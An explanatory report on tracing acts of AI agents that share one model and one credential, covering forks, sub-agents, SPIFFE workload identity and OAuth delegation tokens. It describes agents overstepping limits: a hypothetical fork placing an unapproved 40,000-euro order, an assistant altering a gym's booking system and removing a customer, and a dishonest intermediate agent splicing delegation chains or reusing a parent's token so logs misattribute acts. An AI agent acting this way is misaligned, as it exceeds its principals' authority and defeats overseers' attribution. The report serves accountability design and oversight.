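# Accountability for AI agents that share one model and one set of credentials

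## Copies, sub-agents and the credentials they share

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or placing an order, and other programs carry them out. Accountability for agents means that people can trace an act to the agent that did it, the person or organisation whose authority it used, and whoever must answer for the result. Companies trace the acts of human staff through personal accounts, signatures and logs. These methods are harder to apply to agents because one operator (the organisation that runs them) can run a single model as hundreds of agents at once, and often lets them all present the same key to outside services. If one agent then does harm, the service's log may record only the shared key, not which agent used it.

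### One set of weights, many instances

A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that the developer fixes during training. A server uses the weights to compute a reply to the text it receives. This doesn't change the weights, so the same set can handle many conversations at once. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and context, meaning the text it has received and produced so far. Two instances with the same context can still give different replies, because the software usually picks each next word with some randomness. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

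Where one instance ends and another begins is partly a matter of choice. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises a scheme by the philosopher David Chalmers that separates the model from the physical instance (particular hardware running the model for a time), the virtual instance (the model running on one conversation, whatever the hardware) and the thread (a series of virtual instances that take over one conversation from each other). Hardware is a poor guide for an investigator because, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a single conversation can move among chips in several data centres. The conversation is the thing to look for because it holds the instructions and the earlier steps, even if the provider switched it to another model partway through.

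An agent is one or more instances together with the tools, memory and instructions that let them act. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes how agents are usually built. The model receives a prompt describing the agent and its task, and returns text. Outer software reads that text as the next action, executes it and adds the result to the context. It may also fetch notes from a database before calling the model again. Anything the agent carries over between calls is therefore text that the outer software keeps.

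Agents and instances need not match one to one. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a system for long research tasks in which the controlling software changes a worker's instructions, tools and access with each new assignment, so "browsing agent" and "reviewer" are roles that one process takes on at different times. A single agent can also span several instances, as when an operator stops it, saves its context and resumes it the next day in a new instance.

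### How agents multiply

An agent is easy to copy because its state is mostly text and settings. The operator can start the same configuration again, and Otsuka and colleagues note that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. The operator can also fork an agent by copying its context at some moment and letting both the original and the copy continue. The fork starts with everything its parent had read, including any key in the context, and only outside records show which of the two is older.

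Agents can also start other agents: an orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among sub-agents. As *SwarmBench* (2026) defines the role in its tests of models, the orchestrator creates sub-agents while the task is running and gives each its own role, model, tools and context, so nobody can list them all beforehand. What a sub-agent may do depends heavily on defaults. Under one set of orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation between agents, each sub-agent inherits its parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. Pi, one of eleven systems whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines, offers an add-on that starts each sub-agent as a separate process and does not track how many generations deep the chain has gone. Six security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption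 of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may start sub-agents and lengthen delegation chains (the series of parties through which authority passes) in ways that operators cannot always see.

The number of sub-agents working together has grown quickly. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could direct up to 100 sub-agents. According to Kimi's announcement, its successor K2.6 can direct 300 through 4,000 coordinated steps. In November 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that Anthropic model. The team wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment, and reached the model, the shared files and a shared database through one gateway. Swarms have also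 been in the news for harmful incidents, including the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (mentioned in the introduction to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026).

### What a key, a token and a certificate prove

When an agent calls a service on the network, the service receives a request and a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that it accepts as proof of identity or permission. The service does not receive the agent's weights or context.

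An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one program calls another. An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a customer, whose software attaches it to every request. The service looks up the string to find the account. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for NIST, the US standards institute, stresses that a match proves that the caller has the key but not who the caller is. Any person or program with the key can make the call. API keys also tend to give access to a whole service, with no finer permissions.

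An access token is a string that an authorisation server issues for a limited purpose and usually for a limited time. It may name the user who consented, the program that requested it and the actions it permits. A valid token proves that the server granted that permission. But most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a service that receives one cannot conclude that the presenter is the program it was issued to.

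A certificate, signed by an authority the service trusts, binds a name to a public key. During the connection, the caller signs fresh data with the matching private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. A correct signature proves that the caller can use the private key at that moment. The private key never crosses the network, which makes it much harder to steal in transit. But the name in the certificate may belong to a machine or a whole service, and every process with access to the private key passes the same check. Otsuka and colleagues add that a certificate for a running process authenticates the container but does not establish what the process will do next.

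Even a certificate, then, separates two agents only if the operator has given each of them a secret of its own.

### Why operators let many agents use one key

Agents share credentials mostly because it is the quickest thing to do. NIST says long-lived keys and tokens are often the fastest way to get a trial agent working. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of organisations spent between one and ten days of engineering on authentication and credential handling for a typical agent. That is too long when an orchestrator starts twenty sub-agents for a few minutes. Unless the operator has automated how credentials are issued, the sub-agents will use their parent's.

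Agents can also share a credential for security reasons. In the design that Martin and colleagues describe, the gateway runs outside the sandboxes and makes the calls to Anthropic's service. Storing a key in such a gateway keeps it out of the agents' contexts, where a malicious web page might trick an agent into disclosing it. If the gateway uses one key for all its calls, the outside service has one client, however many agents use the gateway. The gateway can still record which sandbox sent each request, but the operator holds that record, and the service's provider would have to ask for it.

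Credential sharing seems to be common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts as the most common authentication methods, and reports that 21% of organisations keep a real-time register of their agents. Strata, which commissioned that survey, sells identity software and stands to benefit from findings of weak identity management, so the percentages are best read as rough.

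The cost falls on the record. An agent that uses another party's key acts by impersonation: the log shows only the party to whom the key belongs. Under delegation the log would show both the party that gave authority and the party that used it. NIST says that shared credentials create "accountability gaps", and the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners asks developers to build each agent as "a distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. (Security engineers use "principal" for anything that can log in. In the law of agency the principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts, which is the meaning that matters for responsibility.)

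### An order that nobody authorised

Suppose Alice, a purchasing manager, asks an orchestrator to restock her company's warehouse. The orchestrator starts 20 sub-agents from one model and gives each a group of products. All 20 use one API key, which a supplier issued to the company for the supplier's ordering service. Sub-agent 7 starts a copy of itself, 7a, which begins with 7's context and the same key. Then 7a places a 40,000-euro order that Alice did not ask for and nobody else in the company approved. The supplier's log records the time, network address, goods and price, and identifies the client only as Alice's company.

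In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Its user had wanted a booking but had not explicitly approved this method.

An investigator could pin Alice's order at any of seven levels.

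| Level | In the example | What the supplier's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The running copy 7a | Nothing |
| Agent | 7a with its tools, memory and instructions | Nothing |
| Credential | The shared API key | Exactly which key |
| Operator | Alice's company | The account holder, who made the call unless someone else obtained the key |
| Model | The weights that all the sub-agents run | Nothing reliable, though the calling software may state a model name |
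| Model family | The base model and the versions that developers have trained from it | Nothing |
| Principal | Alice, and through her the company | The company as customer, but not Alice |

The level at which to identify an agent depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for the faulty step needs to identify the instance. The supplier can block the credential within seconds, but this also stops the other sub-agents' legitimate orders. If the fault lies in training, the model and its family matter most, because copies at other companies may have the same fault. Otsuka and colleagues sort machine identity into trained model, configured agent, running workload and delegated authority, which covers the technical part of the table. The operator and the principal are the people and organisations who can explain, pay or change something.

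### Which agent acted, who authorised it, who must answer

When people ask "who did it?", they often want to know which agent acted, who authorised the act and who must answer for it. Which agent acted is a fact about a running process, and good logs can establish it. Whether anyone authorised the act depends on the instructions given and their limits. Alice gave the orchestrator a task, and the key technically allowed an order of 40,000 euros, but neither amounts to approval of this order. Who must answer for the act depends on law and contract, and it may be Alice's company even if nobody ever identifies 7a as the agent that acted.

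Arbel and colleagues tell an invented story in which all three questions become hard to answer. In 2030 a home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a family's internet connection, and the copies consult models from other companies. Three months later two FBI agents visit because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheapest helper agents no longer exist. One agent in the chain identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and nobody claims it. A self-reported name is weak evidence without a credential to back it. Arbel and colleagues call tying an AI's act to a human "thin" identification, and telling AI agents apart as agents "thick" identification.

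The log gives Alice's supplier good evidence that someone used the company's key to order these goods at this time. The entry would be the same whether one program or twenty-one were using the key, and whether the caller was 7a, an employee or a thief. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, then uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

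The style of the order would not show that it came from 7a, either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents on one model starting a software project at the same moment, 18 of which chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different backgrounds, but 7 and 7a have the same background up to the fork.

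Alice's company can search its own records using the time and address from the supplier's log. If its software gave every agent an identifier and recorded each start and each tool call, the company can trace the order back through 7a, 7 and the orchestrator to Alice's request. If the software recorded only what the orchestrator did, the company will find the 20 sub-agents that the orchestrator started, but not 7a. The context of 7a, which would show why it placed the order, may have been lost when the process ended. Even with full records, the cause can remain in dispute, because several agents, each with a narrow part of the task, may have contributed to the decision.

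The model's developer can do the least with the supplier's log, which contains the supplier's key but no reference to any exchange with the model. If the developer hosts the model, it has a separate log of requests under the company's account and might be able to use the time of the order to find the reply in which the model produced it. If the company runs downloaded weights on its own machines, the developer has no such log. Even a matching reply would show only the text that the model returned. Alice's company provided the tools that turned this text into a purchase and the key that made the supplier accept it.

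## How a running agent gets a machine identity, and why copies often get the same one

Before AI agents existed, operators of large computer systems were already running thousands of short-lived programs and could not give each one its own password. One widely used solution is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard that lets a program obtain a name and prove it to other programs. Engineers call software that runs for a specific purpose a workload. An agent's outer software, which calls the model and the tools, is a workload too, so Alice's company could use SPIFFE to replace the API key that its 20 sub-agents and the fork 7a share. The company could use the new credentials to tell those agents apart only if it gave each one a different name, but the usual settings give every copy of a program the same name.

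### Names and the documents that prove them

A SPIFFE ID is a string such as `spiffe://staging.example.com/payments/web-fe`. The first part, `staging.example.com`, names the trust domain, meaning the systems that rely on one signing authority. The rest is a path, and the administrator decides what it means. It can name a service or the account that owns the service, or it can be a random string that only someone with access to a separate register can interpret. No central body assigns trust domain names, so two organisations can pick the same one. Identity documents from one will still fail the other's checks, because their signing keys differ.

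Any program can send an ID string, so a workload has to prove that the ID is its own. It does this with an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which can be a certificate or a token. An SVID contains the ID, a signature from the trust domain's authority and, in most forms, a public key. The matching private key stays with the workload.

### From a new machine to a certificate

SPIRE is a reference implementation of the standard. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a central server keeps the register of workloads and signs their SVIDs, while a helper program runs on every node (a physical or virtual machine). In SPIRE, this helper is called an "agent", though it involves no AI.

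The helper must first prove which machine it is on, a step called node attestation. On Amazon's cloud, it fetches an identity document for the machine and passes it to the server, which checks with Amazon that the document is valid. Where no cloud provider can vouch for the machine, the operator can use a key in a security chip or a single-use join token. If the check succeeds, the server gives the helper its own SVID.

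The server then sends the helper the registration entries for workloads that may run on that machine. Each entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with selectors, which are the properties a process must have to receive that ID. For example, an administrator might reserve `payments/web-fe` for processes running under a certain user account from a certain file path. The helper obtains and stores signed SVIDs for these entries, so a workload's certificate is usually ready before the workload requests it.

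Workload attestation begins when a program connects to the helper through a local channel and requests its identity, without presenting a password. The helper gets the program's process ID from the kernel, the core of the operating system, and uses it to look up the program's user, group and other properties. It compares these with the selectors in its entries and returns the SVID for the entry that matches. The program's instructions don't affect which SVID it receives unless the operator has turned them into a property that the helper can look up.

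SVIDs expire quickly. An earlier edition of SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists a default lifetime of one hour, compared with 24 hours for the server's signing key. The helper obtains a replacement before the old SVID expires, so the workload doesn't need to restart. Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. They also affect how quickly corrections take effect. SPIFFE warns that a change to what an SVID asserts takes full effect only when every SVID with the old assertion has expired.

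### Why replicas share a name

Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across many machines. Its basic unit is the pod, which usually holds one copy of a program. When demand rises, Kubernetes starts more pods from the same template, and these replicas normally run under the same service account, a named account for software. According to SPIFFE's *Identifiers*, the standard installation package for SPIRE gives every pod an ID of this form:

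`spiffe://<trust domain>/ns/<namespace>/sa/<service account>`

The namespace is a division of the Kubernetes system, such as "staging". The ID doesn't identify the individual pod, so all replicas get the same ID.

Copies with the same identity may still have different keys. If one registration entry covers several processes on a machine, the helper gives them all the same stored SVID. But the Istio project, whose software manages traffic between services, recommends having a controller register an entry for each new pod, and each entry can then have its own key pair. An investigator could tell two such replicas apart by the serial numbers of their certificates if the receiving service logged the numbers and the operator recorded which pod held which certificate.

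Shared names suit interchangeable web servers. Every replica runs the same code, keeps little data of its own between requests and would answer a given request in much the same way. A database has to verify that a query came from the web front end, but it rarely matters which copy sent it. If a fault in the code makes one copy misbehave, the others have the same fault.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments). The group's draft *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) allows instances to share an identifier when the operator means to treat them as the same workload for authentication, authorisation and auditing. Alice's sub-agents can be treated as the same workload for authentication and authorisation, since the supplier should admit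 all of them and all may place orders. Auditing requires telling them apart, because only one of them placed a 40,000-euro order, probably because of what it had read.

A more exact description of the code would not distinguish sub-agents 7 and 7a, because they run identical code and call the same weights. One of Rosomakho and Salowey's sample identifiers includes a hash, a fingerprint that anyone can compute from the program's code. The hash would reveal tampering with a web server, but it would be the same for both sub-agents. An agent's context also changes at every step, while the helper checks properties only when a program requests its identity. An agent that reads a malicious web page at 10:05 therefore keeps the certificate it received at 10:00.

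### Three ways to name Alice's agents

Suppose the supplier agrees to trust the company's signing authority, and each sub-agent, including the fork 7a, runs in its own pod. The company's administrator can name the pods more or less finely:

```
One ID per deployment
  7    spiffe://alice-co.example/ns/purchasing/sa/restock
  7a   spiffe://alice-co.example/ns/purchasing/sa/restock

One ID per instance
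  7    spiffe://alice-co.example/ns/purchasing/sa/restock/iid-52b1
  7a   spiffe://alice-co.example/ns/purchasing/sa/restock/iid-c9e4

Stable agent ID with an instance part
  7    spiffe://alice-co.example/agent/restock-07/instance/52b1
  7a   spiffe://alice-co.example/agent/restock-07/instance/c9e4
```

| Scheme | What the supplier's log shows | What the supplier can block alone | Registrations and certificates |
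|---|---|---|---|
| One ID per deployment | The restocking software, in any of its 21 copies | All 21 together | As little as one entry, and one certificate per machine |
| One ID per instance | Instance c9e4 | 7a | 21 entries and 21 certificates, and new ones after each restart |
| Stable agent ID with an instance part | Agent restock-07, instance c9e4 | 7a, or 7 and its copies together | The same as for one ID per instance, plus a register of agents |

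Even the coarsest scheme improves on the API key. A certificate is harder to steal, and the log now identifies the restocking software rather than just the company. But 7a and the other 20 still look the same in the log.

If each instance has its own ID, the log links the order to c9e4. That ID is useful only if the company has recorded when c9e4 started, from which parent and with what context. If the company stops sub-agent 7 overnight and resumes it in a new pod, the ID changes and the supplier sees two unrelated IDs. The supplier can also block c9e4, but a new pod with the same context would come back under a new ID.

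A stable agent part in the ID lasts through restarts, but somebody has to decide what counts as the same agent. In the IDs above, 7a keeps the name of the agent it came from, so the log shows their common origin. The company could also register the fork as `restock-07a`, which makes sense if it goes on to do different work. SPIRE can't choose between these names because it can observe only a new pod. The software that creates the fork must label it, and the registration must take the name from that label.

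Combined names also complicate the supplier's rules. Rosomakho and Salowey require services to compare complete identifiers and advise against accepting identifiers by prefix alone unless a policy explicitly allows it. A rule that admits `agent/restock-07` therefore won't admit `agent/restock-07/instance/c9e4`. The supplier needs an explicit prefix rule or a list that it updates for every new instance. The company could instead put the instance in a separate signed field, which SPIFFE's token format permits. But both sides must agree on what the field means, and SPIFFE advises particular caution when they belong to different trust domains, as Alice's company and the supplier do.

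The number of certificates is manageable. If each certificate lasts an hour, 21 instances running around the clock need at least 504 a day, and a team of 1,000 agents like the one Martin and colleagues described would need 24,000. Registration is harder, because an entry has to reach the right helper before a new sub-agent requests its identity, and has to be deleted afterwards. A sub-agent that lives for two minutes may spend a noticeable part of that time waiting. Companies that use a controller to register every pod already do most of this work, even if all their pods share one name. For them, more specific names mostly mean more complicated rules and longer logs.

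### Sub-agents inside one process

An orchestrator can run all 20 sub-agents inside its own process instead of starting a pod for each. Each sub-agent is then a parallel loop that keeps its own context and calls the model. Workload attestation can't tell them apart because the kernel reports the same process ID for all of them. Whichever loop makes a request, the helper finds the same properties and returns the same SVID. The loops also share the memory that holds the private key.

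The orchestrator's software can add a label such as "sub-agent 7" to each request, but the helper cannot check the label. A bug, or an attacker who takes over the process, could put any label on any request. Rosomakho and Salowey rule out relying on an identifier that arrives as plain text outside a verified credential.

Running sub-agents as separate processes is usually not enough to give them different names. The add-on for Pi that starts each sub-agent as its own process gives each one a different process ID, but the helper uses that ID only to look up other properties. Twenty processes that one user starts from one program file will usually match the same entry. To give them 20 different names, the operator must give each process some property that differs, such as a separate user account or pod, and write entries that depend on it. The workers in *ArcticSwarm* change roles within one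 process, and the SVID will not reflect that change.

### What the WIMSE group proposes for agents

The group has changed its definition of a workload. Its first architecture draft, announced in April 2024, defined a workload as a running instance of software (IETF, *I-D Action*, 2024). The July 2026 version, *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), defines it as a logical entity that may have many instances, and lets each operator decide whether an identifier names the entity or a single instance. This fits how companies already use SPIFFE. It also means that an outsider can't tell from a valid identifier whether it stands for one running copy or many, unless the operator has explained its naming policy.

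Salowey and colleagues treat an agent as a workload that acts for somebody else. When it acts without a specific person or service behind the request, they want the action kept clearly distinct, for example through a separate identity. This would help with agents that run their own scheduled jobs. It would probably not have helped Alice, because 7a placed the order while working on a task from her, which would not have triggered a switch of identity.

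Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) apply the group's work to agents in more detail in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The six of them work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. They propose no new protocol. Lombardo defends this choice in IDPro's *Assembly Required*, arguing that the necessary standards already exist but people have failed to put them together, a problem Lombardo calls an "assembly gap." The WIMSE group had adopted the draft by September 2026 and continues it under a new name.

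Under the July text, every agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE ID and can also serve as the agent's OAuth client identifier. The agent's credentials must expire, and the language model must have no access to them. Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys for agents. They want the log of each event to include the agent's identifier, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the action, the decision to allow or deny it, the time, and a number that links related requests.

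Requiring "exactly one identifier" per agent does not ensure that each instance gets its own, because a WIMSE identifier may cover many instances. Alice's company could describe its 21 sub-agents as one agent with 21 instances, give them a single ID and arguably comply. The list of things to log has no separate entry for the instance. An operator could find the right instance using the number that links related requests, but only if its own software assigned these numbers carefully and kept them.

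In a June 2026 review, which Bu (2026) quoted in a reply on the group's mailing list, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but found several gaps. Sheffer thought workload identity suited software that a company builds and manages itself much better than agents that it buys or rents, because the company may be unable to attest those agents or control their identities. Sheffer also asked what happens to an identifier after its agent has gone, since investigators will need to look it up. The July text added the ban Sheffer had requested on giving credentials to the model, but it still covers only the first issue of credentials and their renewal. The omission matters for a fork like 7a, which may exist for minutes and come under investigation months later. SPIRE's defaults won't fill the gap, because the current settings listed by SPIFFE leave the server's audit log off.

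In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026) describes platforms that host many agents for each customer, where the person who creates an agent is usually not the person who may issue credentials for outside services. In practice, all of a customer's agents therefore share one credential, and the outside service cannot tell which agent performed an act. Carleton proposes that the customer's administrator approve the platform once. The platform would then sign a short statement for each agent, and the outside service would accept an agent it had never encountered, without separate registration.

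Each agent in this design has an opaque identifier that never changes, even if someone renames the agent, and never passes to another agent. In Carleton's example, the signed statement lasts five minutes. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it, and access ends when the last statement and any tokens obtained with it have expired. The design removes the registration step that makes per-agent names awkward, but it requires trusting the platform to name its agents truthfully. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, presents the draft as exploratory and not as the company's position, and its section on attribution is still a placeholder. The draft also leaves open whether a fork or a two-minute sub-agent would count as a new agent.

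### Whether copies should share a name

Shared names have good arguments in their favor. One registration and one rule cover any number of copies, and nobody has to clean up after each one. The rule also stays valid as copies start and stop. Some instances exist for only a fraction of a second, as Salowey and colleagues note, so a list of approved instances would always be out of date. Detailed names can also help attackers by revealing how a company arranges its systems and what happens when a system fails.

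These arguments are mostly about permission, for which a shared name is usually enough. Alice's supplier has no reason to give sub-agents 7 and 8 different rights. The arguments are weaker against Carleton's complaint, which is about the record. An operator can keep its own log of which instance sent which request, and that is enough for finding a bug. But in a dispute over 40,000 euros, the supplier would be relying on the operator's unsigned log.

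Salowey and colleagues describe an arrangement that could serve both purposes, in which a workload uses one credential to open a connection and another to identify itself in the request it sends. The first might name the instance and the second the logical workload. They recommend logging both when they are available and relevant. For Alice's company, the supplier's rule would refer to the restocking software, while the log would record 7a's name. This seems to suit agents better than either name alone, though the company would still need a separate pod, or something like it, for every sub-agent.

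The instance's certificate also covers only a single connection, so it doesn't get past any gateway between the sub-agents and the supplier. Salowey and colleagues suggest that a proxy at the company's boundary replace instance names with the name of the overall service, to hide internal details from outsiders. The supplier's log would then identify only the restocking software as a whole, whichever scheme the company used internally.

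## How OAuth tokens record who is acting for whom

A workload certificate normally has no field for the person the program is working for, and it goes no further than the first gateway. An OAuth token travels inside the request, so a gateway can pass it on. A single token can identify both Alice and the agent spending her company's money.

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way to let a program use someone's account without giving it the password. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of an app that a user allows to see their calendar. The user logs in to an authorisation server and approves what the app may do. The server then gives the app, which OAuth calls the client, an access token to attach to its requests. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short lists of named fields, called claims, with the server's signature. The `sub` claim identifies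 the subject, usually the user who gave permission. Other claims give the service that should accept the token (`aud`), the permitted actions (`scope`) and the expiry time (`exp`).

### Two tokens in, one token out

This procedure suits one user and one app. Alice's task passed from an orchestrator to sub-agent 7 and then to the fork 7a, and a plain access token has no standard place to record that history. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, added one. It lets a program send the authorisation server a token it already has and get a different one back, perhaps for another service or with fewer permissions.

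The request must contain a subject token, which represents the party the program wants to act for. It may also contain an actor token, which represents the party that will act. The server checks that each token is valid, applies its own policy and signs a new token. Usually the new token's `sub` claim identifies the subject of the subject token, and its `act` claim identifies the subject of the actor token.

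The `may_act` claim can limit who gets such a token. If that claim in Alice's login token identifies the orchestrator, the server can refuse an exchange that presents any other actor. The claim is optional, and Jones and colleagues also let each server decide whether a program must authenticate before it exchanges a token. They warn that without this check, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

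### Impersonation and delegation side by side

Here are two tokens that the orchestrator might get, with shortened names:

```
Impersonation                    Delegation

{                                {
  "aud": "supplier",               "aud": "supplier",
  "scope": "orders:create",        "scope": "orders:create",
  "sub": "alice"                   "sub": "alice",
}                                  "act": {
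                                     "sub": "orchestrator"
                                   }
                                 }
```

Either token lets the orchestrator order goods with Alice's permissions. With the impersonation token, the supplier cannot distinguish the orchestrator from Alice, so its log will record an order by Alice. With the delegation token, the log can record an order by the orchestrator on Alice's behalf.

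Impersonation is sometimes a reasonable choice. The authorisation server may identify it and restrict the token to a single use, and the supplier's software doesn't need to distinguish agents from people. The problem arises later, when someone has to explain an order and the supplier's evidence identifies a person who never saw it.

For the same reason, a missing `act` claim is not evidence that Alice placed the order in person. According to the examples in the standard, a request with no actor token can produce only impersonation. Even when the program supplies an actor token, the server decides whether to include the actor in the token it issues.

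### The token behind Alice's order

Suppose the supplier accepts tokens from the authorisation server at Alice's company, and each agent can prove its own SPIFFE ID to that server, including a part that identifies the instance. Then one token exchange extends the chain at each step.

| Who requests the token | Subject token | Actor token | Actors in the new token, latest first |
|---|---|---|---|
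| Orchestrator | Alice's login token | The orchestrator's | Orchestrator |
| Sub-agent 7 | The token issued to the orchestrator | 7's | 7, orchestrator |
| Fork 7a | The token issued to 7 | 7a's | 7a, 7, orchestrator |

After the third exchange, 7a has this token:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.alice-co.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "scope": "orders:create",
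  "client_id": "restock",
  "sub": "alice@alice-co.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://alice-co.example/agent/restock-07/instance/c9e4",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://alice-co.example/agent/restock-07/instance/52b1",
      "act": {
        "sub": "spiffe://alice-co.example/agent/orchestrator/instance/1f08"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the issuer, the company's authorisation server. The `aud` claim restricts the token to the supplier's ordering service, and `exp` sets it to expire at 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970. The `scope` claim permits creating orders and sets no limit on their value, so it covers an order for 40,000 euros. The `client_id` claim identifies the client that requested the token, here the restocking software.

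The top-level `sub` claim identifies Alice, whose authority the agents are using. The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, 7a. Nested inside it is the claim for 7, and inside that is the claim for the orchestrator, which acted first. Reading the `act` claims from the innermost outwards therefore gives the order in which authority passed from Alice to the orchestrator, then to 7, then to 7a.

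If the supplier logs the whole token, it has far more information than the API key gave it. It can connect the order to a person, to one running copy and to that copy's parent. The token still doesn't record what Alice asked for or what copy 7 passed on to copy 7a, so, like the API key, it proves permission but not approval. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that `act` captures only the identity of each actor.

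All of this assumes that 7a requested its own token. If the state that 7a copied from 7 includes 7's token, 7a can use that instead, and the log will show that 7 placed the order. OAuth already has a method called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) that ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a program must prove it has the key to use the token. Flanagan reports that in September 2026 the OAuth working group discussed a second method, based on signed web requests. Either method would stop 7a from using 7's token if 7a ran in a separate pod without access to 7's key, but not if both ran in one process and shared its memory.

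Shared names can also make it unclear who delegated to whom. When a program exchanges the same token twice, for example to narrow its permissions, its identifier can appear twice, one entry inside the other. Binula, who was implementing the standard, asked the OAuth mailing list whether to keep both entries or merge them, a case that the standard doesn't address. If all the restocking agents had the same name, a token with "restock" inside "restock" could mean either that 7 had delegated to 7a or that 7 had exchanged its own token a second time.

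### Why only the current actor counts

Jones and colleagues require any service that uses a token to decide on access to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. They describe earlier actors as "informational only".

Alice's supplier may therefore check that Alice is an authorised buyer, that the token permits orders and that 7a is an acceptable agent. It may not use what it knows about 7 or the orchestrator to refuse the order. If it blocked 7 an hour ago for a bad order, for example, it may not reject 7a just because 7 appears further down the chain. The supplier could still block both 7 and 7a by the part of the name they share, `agent/restock-07`, because that is also part of the current actor's identifier.

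The rule keeps access decisions manageable, because a supplier with thousands of customers cannot know what every intermediate agent inside each company does or whether it was entitled to delegate. The rule also leaves most of the work of checking delegation to the authorisation server, which handles each exchange as it happens.

The nested entries, like the "received" lines in an email, are useful to an investigator but not equally reliable. The server's signature covers the whole token, so nobody can alter the chain after issue without breaking the signature. But neither the orchestrator nor 7 signed anything to confirm its own part, and the server took the earlier entries from the token that 7a presented. If the current actor is wrong, requests may start to fail and somebody will look into it. But a wrong entry deeper in the chain causes no failure at a service that follows the rule, so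 the first person to look at it may be an investigator months later.

### Signed tokens for chains that never existed

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya reported a weakness in this arrangement to the OAuth list and called it chain splicing. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* explains that the standard requires the server to validate the subject token and the actor token, but not to check that they belong together. Both tokens can be genuine yet come from different tasks for different people. An honest server may then combine them and sign a token for a chain of delegation that never took place. The service that receives the token will find a correct signature from an issuer it trusts.

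Chhaya found the problem by reading the standard with help from two AI models, and did not report testing a running product. The standard does have this gap, but how many servers it affects is much less certain. To the best of Chhaya's knowledge, no mainstream authorisation server checked the integrity of delegation chains.

A false chain of actors can make the wrong party look responsible, even if no access decision depended on it. Chhaya argues that companies will use whatever is in their logs for audits, for counting the steps between an agent and a person, and for checking that a human was involved. This answers the objection that earlier actors are only informational, so a false history can't give anyone access. The objection also seems weaker because the mismatched party can be the current actor, which does count for access.

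Another expected objection is that OAuth assumes a trustworthy authorisation server. In Chhaya's account the server is trustworthy, and the dishonest party is an agent in the middle that gives the server inputs from different tasks. Chhaya also considers whether it is useful that each step is unsigned, because this lets a company remove internal agents from a chain for privacy. Chhaya suggests replacing a removed entry with a signed statement that something has been removed. Currently, a recipient can't tell a shortened chain from a false one.

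Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) quotes the main replies on the list. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a draft about agents that act for users, agreed that the standard had a "structural blind spot". But Dissanayaka thought that naming every permitted agent in `may_act` beforehand was unlikely to work, because the sub-agents an orchestrator needs are often not known until the task is running. A list of permitted agents could also make tokens very large, and it would not include an agent that replaced a failed one.

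Dissanayaka suggested that an agent go back to the authorisation server whenever it needs to involve another agent. The server would check its policy or, if the risk was high, ask the user, and then issue a token meant for the second agent. At the next exchange, the `aud` claim of the subject token would have to match the `sub` claim of the actor token, so a token meant for one agent could not be exchanged on behalf of another.

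Chhaya supported the idea but pointed out that copies would break a simple comparison. A token might be meant for `agent-x-service`, while the copy identifies itself as `agent-x-instance-47`. The server would need a register of which instances belong to which service, which workload identity systems often lack. Every delegation would also require an extra request to the server, and if the server failed, all delegation between agents would stop. Alice's restocking already takes 22 ordinary exchanges: one for the orchestrator, 20 for the sub-agents and one for 7a.

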